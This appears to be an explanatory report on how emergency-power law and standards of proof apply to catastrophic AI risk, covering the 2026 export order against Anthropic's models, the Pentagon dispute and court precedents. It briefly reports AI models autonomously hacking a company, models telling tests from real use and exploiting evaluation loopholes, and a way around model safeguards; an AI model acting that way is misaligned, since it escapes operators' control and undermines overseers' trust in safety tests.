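# Emergency powers and catastrophic AI risk: what evidence the law demands and whether it can be met

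## What emergency powers are and what it takes to justify them

An emergency power is legal authority to act faster or further than ordinary law allows, available only when a stated kind of danger exists. Governments have used such powers mostly against wars, natural disasters, epidemics and unrest. Artificial intelligence (AI) fits that pattern badly, because officials may fear that an AI model could cause mass harm before it has caused any. A legislature may need years to pass a law that deals with the danger. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Officials can entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data can leave the public exposed.

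In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the developer Anthropic a letter forcing it to withdraw its two most powerful models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the letter "standardless". Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would let officials shut AI systems down, but Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that nobody has settled who may order a shutdown or when. They also cite a poll in which six in ten American adults rated the destruction of humanity by AI as at least a moderate risk, a level of public alarm that creates pressure to act but does not satisfy any legal test.

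In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), Frazier warns that fear of AI may make emergency rule normal before any emergency occurs. But in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), Colgan, Bradley and colleagues found that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. Both could be right, since a government can have too much power over one kind of AI risk and too little over another.

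Three dangers dominate the debate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named all three in June 2026 when he called for mandatory outside testing of models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

- **Help with biological weapons.** A model could give a person without specialist training meaningful help in developing a biological weapon. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule this out, according to Bengio and colleagues.
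- **Large cyberattacks.** A model could help attackers find and exploit software flaws fast enough to hit many hospitals, banks or power companies at once. AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations.
- **Loss of control.** An AI system could act outside its developer's or operator's control in a way that people cannot readily stop. The sponsors of one shutdown bill cited an episode in which OpenAI's models hacked the startup Hugging Face autonomously and without anyone intending it, as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reported.

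### The parts of an emergency power

The usual case for emergency powers is that legislators cannot predict every crisis, so the laws they wrote for normal times may fall short. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* explains that amending those laws during a crisis could take too long, or could damage principles that people hold sacred the rest of the time. Emergency powers are therefore meant to be temporary. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) describes them as extraordinary leeway that lasts until the emergency passes or Congress has time to act.

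Most emergency statutes have five parts: a trigger, a decision-maker, a permitted measure, a time limit and a route to court. The trigger is the condition that must be met before anyone may use the power. Part 2 of the United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is a convenient example because it contains all five parts in a few pages.

Its trigger requires an event or situation that "threatens serious damage" to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption of energy, money, communications or health services, so a large AI-assisted cyberattack would easily qualify. The emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be "about to occur", which is the hardest condition to meet for a government worried about a model that has done nothing yet. New rules must also be necessary, and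 the need for them must be urgent.

The monarch makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them if arranging the order would cause serious delay. The regulations may do anything that an Act of Parliament could do, including confiscating property, banning specified activities and setting aside other statutes. But they may not conscript people, ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act or create offences that carry more than three months in prison.

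The regulations lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they lapse after 30 days, though ministers may make new ones. Ministers must also consider the importance of keeping the High Court able to hear challenges. Judges may treat the regulations as subordinate legislation under the Human Rights Act, so they can strike them down for violating rights, which they cannot do to an Act of Parliament.

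Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) has the same parts but sets a narrower test for declaring an emergency. It defines a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation that seriously endangers Canadians or the country's sovereignty and that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. Unless Cabinet continues it, a declaration expires after 30 days for a public order emergency and 90 days for a public welfare emergency such as a flood or an epidemic. Both Houses of Parliament must consider a motion to confirm the declaration.

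The main American framework makes it much easier to declare an emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives the president broad discretion to do so, and by Goitein's count a declaration makes available powers in 137 provisions of other statutes. Some of those provisions set further conditions, so an official has to look for the evidentiary test in the particular statute rather than in the declaration.

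### Proof, review and burden

People who argue about whether the evidence was enough for an emergency order often confuse three things. The *standard of proof* is how sure the decision-maker must be that the trigger is met. The *burden of proof* is a particular party's duty to meet that standard; the ICLR's *Burden and standard of proof* gives the example of the prosecutor in a criminal trial. The *standard of review* is how closely a court later re-examines the decision. It ranges from near-total deference, where judges accept the official's judgement, to strict scrutiny, which few measures survive. The LSU Law Center's *Standard of Review* notes that the choice among these levels often settles the case.

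In February 2022 protesters against COVID-19 policy in Canada blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. Cabinet invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time, prohibited certain assemblies and required banks to freeze some protesters' accounts. The Act's standard of proof required Cabinet to believe "on reasonable grounds" that an emergency existed. In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal held in *2026 FCA 6* that Cabinet had failed to show such grounds.

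The standard of review was reasonableness. The judges, quoted in the legal scholar Paul Daly's post *Not Such an Emergency* (Administrative Law Matters, 2026), asked whether Cabinet had acted reasonably in finding reasonable grounds to believe there was a threat to Canada's security, not whether the threat had actually existed. The government could therefore have won even if it had been wrong about the danger.

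The government lost partly because of the burden of proof. In Canadian judicial review, the challenger ordinarily has to show that a decision was unreasonable. But when government lawyers argued after the fact that the army could not have helped the police, the court replied that Cabinet should have supplied evidence of this at the time, because "it is for the decision-maker to establish the reasonableness of its decision". The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October to hear an appeal, with written arguments due into May 2027, according to its docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026).

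### The ladder of standards

Lawyers rank standards of proof from weak to strong. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) sets out most of the American ones. The clearest wording of "reasonable grounds" comes from a Canadian case, *Chiau v. Canada* (1998), in which the court required "a bona fide belief in a serious possibility based on credible evidence".

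| Standard | What the decision-maker needs | Agreed number |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | A genuine belief in a serious possibility, resting on credible evidence | None, but below 50% |
| Substantial evidence | Enough relevant evidence that a reasonable person could accept the conclusion, even if another conclusion were open | None |
| More likely than not ("preponderance of the evidence", "balance of probabilities") | The fact is more probable than its opposite | Anything above 50% |
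| Clear and convincing evidence | The fact is highly probable | None, but more than a bare majority |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A firm conviction, with no real possibility of the opposite | None |

Only the "more likely than not" standard has a probability that courts agree on. English lawyers sometimes unofficially call the criminal standard the 99% test. The ranking of "substantial evidence" among the standards is also only approximate. American courts use the phrase mainly when they review an agency's findings, and it measures how much support the record contains more than how confident anyone should be. It is partly a standard of proof and partly a standard of review, which is one reason people confuse the two.

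The lower standards of proof require less than many people expect. American police need "probable cause" to make an arrest, a standard close to reasonable grounds. The US Supreme Court found probable cause to arrest all three occupants of a car in which an officer had discovered cocaine. If only one of them owned the drug, the chance that any given occupant was the owner would have been one in three. Even a brief stop, however, requires specific facts that the officer can put into words, and a hunch is not enough.

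In criminal law, the required proof generally rises with the severity of the intrusion, and the Congressional Research Service notes that each standard reflects how much risk of error society will accept. But emergency law often allows very severe measures on a fairly low standard of proof, on the theory that waiting for better proof is itself dangerous. The Canadian judges moved partway back towards the ordinary rule by demanding a "robust justification" from Cabinet because the consequences of invoking the Act were so grave.

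The standard of proof applies to whatever fact the statutory trigger specifies, and that fact may itself be a risk. An engineer can be almost certain that a dam has a one-in-fifty chance of failing this winter. That evidence falls far short of even "more likely than not" if the statute requires that the dam *will probably fail*, but it might satisfy the strictest standard in the table if the statute requires that the dam *threatens* the town. The British Act uses the second kind of wording, since a situation can qualify if it "may cause" loss of life. Whether the evidence about an AI model is strong enough therefore depends on exactly what the statute requires someone to prove.

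### Four questions about the danger

The statutes use different words, but nearly all of them come down to four questions about the danger and the response to it.

1. How probable is the harm?
2. How severe would it be?
3. How soon would it come?
4. Would a milder measure do?

The third question concerns the requirement of imminence, which can mean either that the harm will happen soon or that the last chance to prevent it will soon pass. A threat can meet the second version but not the first when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Misuse might be a year away, but nobody can recall the weights once other people have downloaded them.

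The fourth question concerns proportionality, the test that a measure must suit its aim, go no further than needed and not do more harm than it prevents. British ministers must declare that the effect of their regulations is "in due proportion" to the emergency. In the Canadian case, the Federal Court of Appeal accepted that the government had a pressing reason to target the protesters' money. But it objected that banks had to disclose property without a warrant or any set procedure, when a less intrusive search could have worked. If officials ordered a developer to withdraw an AI model from everyone, they would have to explain why blocking one dangerous category of request would not have been enough. They might answer that the block was easy to evade, but they would need evidence for that too.

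Evidence of danger cannot answer every legal objection to the use of emergency powers. Under the major questions doctrine, a US agency or the president needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political significance. If Congress has not clearly given that authority, the official loses however real the danger was. The doctrine came up in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), where the U.S. Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 emergency statute, did not let the president impose tariffs. Chachko's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law* reports that US Customs expects to refund about $166 billion in duties as a result.

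It is less clear how much the major questions doctrine now matters. The Court's main analysis relied on the statute's text and structure (Lim, 2026, *What Makes a Question "Major"?*), and only three justices applied the doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that it looks "more tenuous" than before. Still, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (King, Farah and Clark, 2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts, one of the three, rejected the idea that emergency statutes are exempt. A lawyer defending an order against a major AI developer would be unwise to count on an exemption.

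### What "speculative" can mean

Opponents of emergency action on AI often call the feared catastrophe speculative. The word has at least three meanings, and each needs a different reply.

A harm can be speculative because it is *improbable*. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike in a given year, and it is tiny. More research will probably not change the estimate much, and the dispute is over how much protection a small chance of a huge loss deserves.

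A threat can be speculative because its *probability is unknown*. In the first days after doctors find a new virus, nobody may be able to say how likely it is to spread widely among people. More evidence helps in such cases, if there is time to collect it. The Canadian judges had something close to this in mind when they criticised the government for "speculation as to what might happen" if the protests continued. They saw little hard evidence of serious violence or threats of it, apart from a cache of weapons at one border crossing, at Coutts in Alberta. Serious violence at a protest is not wildly improbable, but Cabinet did not have the evidence to say how likely it was.

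A harm can also be speculative because it is *without precedent*. That rules out evidence from past cases, but not other kinds of evidence. No one had set off a nuclear explosion before July 1945, yet the physicists who built the device had good reason to expect one because they understood the mechanism.

Different fears about AI involve these meanings to different degrees. Cyberattacks have many precedents, but it is uncertain how much worse AI will make them. A catastrophe from loss of control would be unprecedented, and people who have studied the question disagree widely about how likely it is. Testing should narrow that disagreement, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous capability before release, which makes a clean test result weaker evidence of safety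 than it appears.

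## Choosing a legal power, and how the United States used one against AI models in 2026

A federal official who wants to order an AI model off the market must use a power that Congress created for another purpose, such as directing war production, countering foreign threats or controlling trade in sensitive technology.

Four statutes matter most. The National Emergencies Act governs how a president declares an emergency. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block foreign transactions. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and demand information from industry. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology to foreigners.

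| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What must go on record | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | A "national emergency", which the Act does not define | The president | A published declaration and a list of the statutes the president will use, but no evidence | The Act provides no route, so challengers usually attack the measures that follow |
| IEEPA (1977) | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" to security, foreign policy or the economy, with its source wholly or largely abroad | The president, who must also declare an emergency | A report to Congress on the threat and why the measures are necessary | Yes, in ordinary lawsuits; the government may show classified evidence to the judge in private |
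| Defense Production Act (1950) | For priority orders, whatever the president "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | The president or an agency acting for him | Little for priority orders; for information demands, a defined purpose and assurance that no adequate data exist elsewhere | Yes, in ordinary lawsuits |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Technology "essential to the national security", or an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence will get an item | The Commerce Department, often with other departments | For a letter to one company, no published evidence | Barely; the Act rules out the usual challenge to an agency's reasoning |

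Companies usually challenge an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set the decision aside if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority. They cannot use that statute against an export order. Instead, they have to argue that the order violated the Constitution or that the Commerce Department had no power to issue it, and showing that the government's evidence was thin will rarely be enough to prove either.

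### Little evidence, narrow measures

None of these statutes requires an official to show that harm is probable. Congress has controlled the powers mainly by limiting what officials may do with them. Statutes on unsafe products and workplaces allow more direct orders, but they require stricter findings of danger.

A declaration under the National Emergencies Act only activates powers in other statutes, so IEEPA is more useful. But IEEPA requires that the threat come largely from abroad and that the measure concern property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. President Biden used it in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. It would be much harder to use against an American company whose model was endangering Americans. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on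 TikTok. An AI developer could argue that the exemption also covers a model's answers.

The Defense Production Act has already caused one dispute over AI. In October 2023 Biden used it to make developers report when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Officials had long used the same information-gathering power to survey defence suppliers. Critics objected that Congress had passed the Act to secure supplies for national defence, and that the government had no shortage of AI models and was not trying to buy these. They argued that the power was meant for finding out what industry could produce, and that Biden was using it to supervise the safety of products.

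The government had a reasonable answer. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and officials cannot prepare for an AI-assisted attack on a power grid without knowing what the models can do. No court resolved the question. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule. Even if the reporting requirement was lawful, it only gave the government information. The Act's power over contracts can compel a company to supply the government, which is nearly the opposite of stopping a dangerous model.

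### The tariff case

Trump imposed the tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in response to two foreign threats, an influx of illegal drugs and "large and persistent" trade deficits. He had declared a national emergency over each in 2025, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc., et al., v. Trump* (2026) recounts.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (2026). IEEPA allows the president to "regulate" imports, but the majority held that this does not include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* identifies the distinction between regulating and taxing as the core of the opinion.

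The Court therefore did not need to decide whether either emergency was real, or whether a trade deficit that has lasted for decades can be "unusual". In 2025 a lower court, the Court of International Trade, had held that the drug tariffs did not "deal with" drug trafficking, as IEEPA requires, because they only put pressure on foreign governments. The Supreme Court did not rule on that reasoning either.

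Trump's emergency declarations could outlast the measures based on them. After the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling, he ended planned tariffs on countries that supplied oil to Cuba but kept the emergency he had declared over Cuba.

The ruling leaves the president's power to block foreign transactions involving AI largely intact. An order that stopped foreign customers from buying access to an American model would resemble ordinary sanctions. It would be much harder to defend stopping an American company from training a model in Texas, since that might involve no foreign property.

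### The June 2026 order

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing their most advanced models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, a compulsory power, against Anthropic's models.

The order followed an American company's warning to senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to public reporting summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This could have let users direct the models to find previously unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports Anthropic's reply that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

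On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Commerce had often sent such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China, but Just Security notes that the breadth of this use was unprecedented.

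Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was the Export Control Reform Act's power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters obtained the letter and reported that Lutnick had raised that risk, as Kim (2026) relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*.

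The government could support its claim of danger more easily than its claim of legal authority. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis. But the law firm identifies three problems with the way Commerce used the law:

- **The model as technology.** Export law covers information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not identify any item for which people needed these models.
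- **Remote use as an export.** Anthropic's customers send requests to its computers and receive answers, without ever receiving the model itself. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and it had never withdrawn that advice.
- **A worldwide ban.** The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries. Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, including citizens of close allies.

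Congress was also considering a bill to let Commerce control remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented extension of export law to the mere use of a model. The bill is not conclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about an existing power. Commerce could also point out that the 2018 Act mentions informing a person that a licence is required as one kind of interim control.

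The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic said it had no technical means of excluding only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide. Americans lost access too, including any hospital that was using the models to check its own software. Officials considering a similar restriction need to ask what a company will have to do to comply, because the restriction may affect far more people than it legally covers.

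On 26 June Commerce relaxed the order for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement, and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said the approved users included organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Commerce ended the controls on both models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

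The government did not publish the order, its reasons or the evidence behind it. Outsiders had to piece together the case from a leaked letter, Anthropic's statements and press reports. They could not tell whether officials had tested the reported weakness themselves, compared it with weaknesses in rival models or considered a narrower restriction. Just Security adds that the silence encouraged speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

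One Fable 5 customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, sued on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. That was a sensible argument given how little review the export statute allows. But Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, so the government could argue that the judge had nothing left to decide. An emergency order can therefore do a great deal of damage and be withdrawn before a court rules on whether it was lawful.

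### A voluntary framework

OpenAI limited a release at the government's request, without being ordered to. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it announced that it had shown its GPT-5.6 models to the government in advance and would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to Mayer Brown.

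The June executive order called for developers to give the government access to their top models for up to 30 days before release. It expressly created no licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) argues that the administration has built a licensing system in practice. A developer may legally refuse to take part, but after seeing Commerce force a competitor to withdraw two models overnight, few would want to test whether officials would do it again.

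Calling this "licensing" overstates the position in one respect. A true licensing system has published criteria, and a company that meets them can appeal if officials refuse it a license. Conner points out that the administration had not published its framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. In early November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that officials were still withholding the framework.

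An informal request is the easiest power for an official to use. It needs no trigger, finding of danger or written record, and a company that agrees to it has little to challenge in court. Those are also good reasons to distrust it. Mayer Brown suggests a more formal alternative, in which Commerce would identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control for every model that has them. Developers would then know in advance what evidence would lead to a restriction.

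### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best guide to how American judges treat evidence about an AI model, because two federal courts examined it and reached opposite results. The dispute began over contract terms, though, and nobody claimed that Anthropic's models were about to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic allowed the military to use its Claude models but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor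 could do any business with it.

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. It was the first time the government had designated an American company in this way, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). He relied on two procurement statutes with different tests:

- **Section 3252 of title 10** covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones he considered.
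- **The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018** covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. Suppliers have 60 days to challenge an exclusion in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as explained by Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

Anthropic won the case about section 3252. Judge Rita Lin, who sits on a federal trial court in California, called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Michael had also been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and the Pentagon's rules assigned the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence,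 not to him.

Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government produced no evidence of how Anthropic could do this, and its lawyers later stopped relying on the claim. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access a model once the military had installed it and that the Pentagon tested each new version before use. The day after the designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage military systems.

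Hegseth had written that no milder measure was available, but Lin found nothing to suggest that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon could have used its normal procedures to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. Lin accepted that judges owe officials deference on national security, but held that even "maximum deference" could not make up for the lack of any articulable reason to suspect sabotage. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. It had violated the company's right to due process as well, she found, because officials had not heard from the company first and had shown no urgency that would excuse this.

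The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 Act. In April, it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. In that decision, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's need for AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

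The majority relied heavily on its reading of "manipulate". Katsas held that the word requires no bad motive, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was likely to become a saboteur. It was enough that the company shapes what each new version of Claude will and will not do. He answered the point that Anthropic cannot alter installed models by saying that the military cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without studying every possible use of Claude. He found any failure to give advance notice harmless because Anthropic had since put its case to Hegseth and lost.

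Much of the split therefore arose because the two statutes required the government to prove different things. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, which defines risk more narrowly. But the definitions cannot explain why the courts disagreed about free speech and due process, since the same Constitution applied in both cases. On due process, Lin wanted specific evidence of urgency, whereas the D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the Pentagon needed to move quickly. The government's chances in a dispute over a dangerous model could depend heavily on which approach the court takes.

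Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant to stop deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that the majority's reading would let the Pentagon treat an openly negotiated restriction as a security threat. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower law.

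Both cases may continue for years. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that they would probably agree, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain but does not stop the public from using it. Lin's ruling set aside the section 3252 designation, though *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) expected the government to appeal.

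## How courts review a claimed emergency

Judges reviewing an emergency order usually ask whether the legislature gave the official this power, whether the official had adequate grounds for using it, and whether the measure went further than the danger required. They seldom begin by deciding for themselves whether an emergency exists. When governments lose, it is mostly because they lacked authority for what they did or chose a measure poorly suited to the danger, and rarely because the court doubted that the danger was real.

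### The smallpox case

The leading American precedent is the Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). A state statute let local boards of health order vaccination when they thought public health required it. In February 1902, with smallpox spreading in Cambridge, the city's board ordered vaccination for every resident who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897. Henning Jacobson refused a free vaccination, and a court fined him five dollars.

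Jacobson tried to prove at trial that vaccination was harmful and did not work. The trial judge excluded all his evidence as immaterial, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that legislators had to choose between rival medical theories and did not have to leave the choice to a judge or jury. A court could overturn a public health measure only if it had "no real or substantial relation" to protecting the public, or if it was "beyond all question, a plain, palpable invasion" of constitutional rights.

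A government can pass that test very easily, but the facts of the case also made it easy for the justices to defer. Nobody disputed that smallpox was present and spreading. Most doctors had supported vaccination for nearly a century, and the penalty was small. Harlan warned that courts could step in if officials went far beyond what public safety reasonably required.

An official who ordered a developer to withdraw an AI model would probably face a dispute over whether there was any danger at all, and would not have a century of experience with the remedy to rely on. *Jacobson* is good authority for deferring to officials about how to fight a known danger, but it gives much less support for deferring to them about whether the danger exists.

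### The pandemic cases

In the first months of COVID-19, American courts disagreed about how closely to examine restrictions on public gatherings. The Supreme Court did not intervene for about three months, according to *The Essential Free Exercise Clause* (Blackman, 2021).

In *S. Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to deny a church's request to block California's cap on attendance at worship. The cap was 100 people or a quarter of a building's capacity, whichever was lower. Chief Justice Roberts noted that COVID-19 had killed more than 100,000 Americans and had no known cure. He wrote that officials' latitude "must be especially broad" when they act amid medical and scientific uncertainty (quoted in Church Law & Tax).

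None of the justices doubted that the virus was dangerous, but they disagreed about what to compare a church service with. Roberts compared it with concerts and lectures, which California restricted at least as severely, while Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, chose supermarkets and offices, which had no such cap. No other justice joined Roberts's opinion, but Blackman calls it "very influential".

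Six months later, the Court stopped deferring. On 25 November 2020, again by five votes to four, it blocked New York Governor Andrew Cuomo's limits on attendance at religious services (SCOTUSblog, *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn, New York v. Cuomo*). Cuomo had limited services to 10 people in the areas with the most infections and 25 in less affected areas. In the 10-person areas, businesses he classed as essential, including acupuncturists and campsites, could admit as many people as they liked.

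The majority accepted that slowing the spread of COVID-19 was a compelling interest. But because Cuomo had treated religious services worse than comparable activities, the justices applied strict scrutiny and found that the limits were not narrowly tailored to the danger. The limits applied even to churches that could seat 1,000 people. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, New York did not claim that anyone had caught the virus at the applicants' services, and it had not shown that milder limits would have endangered public health.

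The Court probably became stricter partly because officials had had more time to collect evidence, but its membership had also changed. Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg in October, and the other eight justices voted on the same sides as they had in May, so officials cannot count on a fixed period of deference at the start of an emergency.

In February 2021, in its second ruling in *S. Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, the U.S. Supreme Court blocked California's total ban on indoor worship in some areas but left in place a 25% capacity limit and a ban on singing. Roberts deferred to the state's finding that singing indoors was especially risky. He did not defer to its conclusion that the safe number of worshippers in even the largest cathedral was zero, which suggested to him that officials had not properly considered the interests at stake.

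Justice Samuel Alito would have gone further, ending the capacity limit and the singing ban after 30 days unless California clearly demonstrated that nothing milder would reduce infections as much. Few emergency orders against an AI model could pass his test, because officials would need evidence about every plausible alternative.

*Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) concerned the limits of a 1944 statute that allows measures necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had relied on it to ban evictions in counties with high rates of infection, reasoning that evicted tenants would move into crowded homes and spread the virus.

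The Supreme Court blocked the ban by six votes to three. The majority considered the public's interest in fighting the virus indisputable. But the statute listed measures that act directly on a disease, such as fumigation and the destruction of infected animals, and the majority thought a ban on evictions was too different from these. The ban protected at least six million tenants, and the majority said Congress would have had to clearly authorise such a sweeping measure. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that the statute's words were broad enough to allow the ban and that judges should not second-guess the CDC while infections were surging.

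Stronger evidence about the virus would not have saved the eviction ban or the vaccine-or-test rule for large employers at issue in *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), because the Court blocked both for lack of statutory authority. It might have helped New York, if officials could have shown that small services in large churches were spreading the disease. A lawyer reviewing a draft order against an AI developer should therefore check whether the statute authorizes the order before examining the test results.

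### Canada's convoy case

The judges who ruled on Canada's convoy protests came closer to rejecting the claim that a danger existed. A change in the law had allowed courts to examine such claims. Under the old War Measures Act, a Cabinet proclamation was "conclusive evidence" that a war, invasion or insurrection existed, so judges could not question it. The bill that became the Emergencies Act at first let Cabinet act if it was "of the opinion" that there was an emergency. According to the Federal Court of Appeal, Parliament replaced that wording with "reasonable grounds" in about 20 places so that people could challenge the government in court.

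Similar wording had not led to serious review in wartime Britain. The home secretary could detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" had hostile associations. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he only had to honestly think he had such cause. Lord Atkin's lone dissent later became celebrated, but Administrative Law Matters notes that judges continued to defer reflexively to governments in emergencies.

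In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of Canada's Federal Court read the phrase more strictly. He required more than suspicion but less than proof on a balance of probabilities, according to ACLRC (2024), an Alberta civil liberties research centre. He described the standard as the point where "credibly-based probability replaces suspicion", as Canadian Lawyer reported, and said that a mere possibility was not enough. The older case, *Chiau*, used the phrase "serious possibility", which sounds more lenient and would suit a government worried about a one-in-a-hundred catastrophe much better.

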